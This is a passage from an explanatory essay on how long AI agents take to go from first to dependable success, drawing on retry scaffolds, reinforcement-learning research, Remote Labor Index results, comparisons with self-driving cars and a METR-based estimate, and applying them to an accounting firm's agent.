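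A better scaffold can help even more. Mungel recommends a fixed sequence of steps, a check after each one, a limited number of retries, and a person to take over when the retries run out. His ten-step job, with 90% success at each step, succeeds 35% of the time without retries. With up to three tries per step, a step fails only once in 1,000 times, if the check catches every mistake and the tries are independent. The whole job then succeeds 99% of the time. The gain is smaller in practice, because a real check misses some mistakes and an agent that misunderstands a step may well misunderstand it three times.

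Human back-up raises the success rate of the service but not that of the AI system. Karpathy expects AI to handle about 80% of call-centre volume and pass the rest to people, who would each supervise several AI systems. Patel points out that if AI does 99% of a job and nothing can be finished without the remaining 1%, the people who can do that part become more valuable, and their pay may rise until AI can do it too.

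The remaining method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, changes the model itself. The model attempts a problem several times, a program marks the answers, and the training software adjusts the network to make the choices in the better attempts more likely. This partly supports the partner's argument. Training can begin only if some attempts succeed, so a first success may mean that the problem has come within reach of the method. A model that succeeds once in 100 tries gives the software plenty of successes to reward, while one that succeeds once in a million gives it almost none.

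### New abilities or more frequent successes?

Researchers disagree about whether such training gives a model new abilities or only makes its rare successes frequent. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* that training can give a model new abilities by making it succeed more often at individual steps. If a problem takes five steps and a model gets each right 30% of the time, it solves the problem 0.24% of the time (0.3^5). If training on single steps raises each to 70%, the model solves the problem 16.8% of the time (0.7^5), even though it never practised the whole problem.

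To test this, they invented symbolic puzzles based on four algebraic systems, so that a model couldn't have memorised the answers. They trained models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on 12,800 single operations and tested them on 800 problems that each chained two to five operations. The product of a model's success rates on the individual steps predicted its success on the chains well, with correlations from 0.69 to 0.96. Training also made the models worse at some problems, including some single steps, because it rewards average performance, which can rise even as performance on a minority of problems falls.

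The experiment supports the claim that better steps make long chains feasible. Whether the result is a new ability depends on the success rate chosen as the threshold. Wang and colleagues treat a problem as beyond a model if its success rate is below about 2.3%, the upper limit that the rule of three gives after 128 straight failures. But a model with a 0.24% success rate has a 27% chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 tries, and a 91% chance in 1,000, so it could already solve the problem very occasionally. They also call a problem reliably solvable from a success rate of 12.5%, which is too low for work such as accounting.

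Yue and colleagues, however, found in 2025 that training raised pass@k when k was small but lowered it when k was large. Pass@k is the share of problems a model solves at least once in k tries, so the trained models solved fewer different problems than the originals when both had many tries. For example, suppose a model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, and training raises one rate to 90% and lowers the other to zero. The average success rate climbs from 10% to 45%, but pass@100 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

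Both effects probably occur, depending on the training problems. The dispute matters less for dependability than it seems, because the accounting firm would be happy with an agent whose rare successes had become frequent. The firm should worry more about the second problem in the example, that a model may get worse at unusual returns as it improves on common ones. It won't notice this if it looks only at the average.

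### Two months and thirteen months

AI agents doing digital work have improved much faster than self-driving cars. The best result on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% of freelance projects in about 13 months. Programming may have changed even faster. In his October 2025 interview, Karpathy said coding agents still seemed to him like elementary-school pupils. As quoted in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, he later said they had changed fundamentally that December and he couldn't remember when he had last corrected one. This is one expert's impression rather than a measured rate, but he describes himself as very unimpressed by demos.

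These cases don't refute the march of nines, because most of the progress happened before the first nine. Measured in nines, an agent that completes 41.3% of projects is less than a quarter of the way to 90%. The same progress looks much bigger when measured by the odds of success (successes divided by failures), another common scale. The odds rose from 0.026 to 0.70, a factor of 27, while going from 90% to 99% multiplies them by only 11. If the odds grew by another factor of 27 in the next 13 months, the best agent would complete 95% of the projects.

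Nobody knows whether these agents will reach 95%. Progress could stall well short of that, because some projects may depend on a skill that agents lack and evaluators may disagree about some of the others. But anyone who expects progress everywhere to be as slow as it was for self-driving cars has to explain why these agents have improved so quickly.

### Why driving was slow

Ease of checking is probably the most important difference. A program can verify a formal proof in seconds and run a thousand software tests overnight. Engineers can therefore find a failure that occurs once in 1,000 attempts before any customer does. Automatic checks also make retries possible and provide the scores that reinforcement learning needs. Nobody can check a new driving system's death rate in this way. Simulators help, but the final evidence comes from millions of miles on real roads.

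The harm a failure can do affects how many nines of reliability a job needs. Driving needs more than animation because a bad turn can injure a pedestrian, while a client can simply reject a bad animation. Karpathy gave this as one reason self-driving cars took so long. He said important software has the same problem, since a single security flaw can expose the personal data of millions of people. Patel replied that a human driver makes a mistake on average every 400,000 miles, or about every seven years, and that a coding agent would be much harder to release if it had to meet such a standard. He added that the agent would write seven years' worth of code in far less time, so its serious mistakes would come sooner.

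An AI system that rarely succeeds can still be useful if it can retry. A mathematician can discard 99 failed proofs, but a self-driving car gets one try at each junction and has milliseconds to decide. Even in digital work, the chance to retry can end suddenly. The firm can run its agent on the furniture maker's ledgers ten times before it files the return, but a mistake in the filed return may lead to a penalty.

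A job also takes longer to automate if its conditions vary a lot. Karpathy gives the example of radiologists, who Geoffrey Hinton predicted would soon be obsolete. Computers did become very good at recognising things in medical images, but the number of radiologists kept growing, because the job also involves dealing with patients and many other complications. Karpathy expects call centre work to be easier to automate, since the calls are similar to one another.

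Patel gave another reason to expect faster progress now. Much of the work on self-driving cars went into getting them to see and to handle slightly unfamiliar situations, such as a person waving traffic through. Today's models already have some of this general understanding, so using them in a new field may be more like taking a working car to a new city. Karpathy only partly agreed, because he thinks the models still have many gaps. He did agree that software spreads far more easily than cars, since each car has to be built. But law, insurance and public attitudes can delay either.

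### Estimating the wait

Nobody seems to have published a study that measures the delay between first and dependable success across many tasks. Such a study would have to record when a system first succeeded at each task, then test later systems repeatedly until one succeeded, say, 299 times in a row. It would also have to include the tasks on which no system became dependable. Otherwise it would count only the successes, like a history of self-driving that mentions only Waymo.

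METR's time horizons allow a rough estimate for software. On METR's curve, the odds of success at a task of length t are (h ÷ t)^β, where h is the 50% horizon. Each time the horizon doubles, the odds grow by a factor of 2^β. If the horizon doubles every D months, the time it takes to raise the success rate from p to q is

months = (D ÷ β) × log₂(odds of q ÷ odds of p)

With the recent doubling time of 3.6 months and a β of 0.8, the odds double every 4.5 months. For a task of any fixed length, that gives these delays:

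| From | To | Months |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 19 |
| 50% | 80% | 9 |
| 80% | 90% | 5 |
| 90% | 99% | 16 |
| 99% | 99.9% | 15 |

By this estimate, agents would succeed 99% of the time in about four years at a task they manage one time in twenty today. Each nine after the first, such as the step from 90% to 99%, would take about 15 months. This agrees with Karpathy's rule that each nine takes the same effort, but it isn't evidence for the rule, because a logistic curve with a steady doubling time always spaces the nines about evenly. METR hasn't measured success rates as high as 99%, and the delays would double if the horizon grew half as fast. The formula can also be too pessimistic. It gives about 21 months for the rise on the Remote Labor Index, which took 13.

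To go from 80% to 98%, the firm's agent has to cut its failures to a tenth. That would take about 16 months by the formula, or perhaps 20 to 30 going by Karpathy's recollection of Tesla. The retiring accountant's successor would have at least a year's work, and much more if the agent fails because of missing documents that it never learns to ask for. A temporary contract might suit both the firm and the successor. Before signing it, the partners could read the agent's last fifty wrong returns, because they would learn more about the wait from the causes of those failures than from either estimate.
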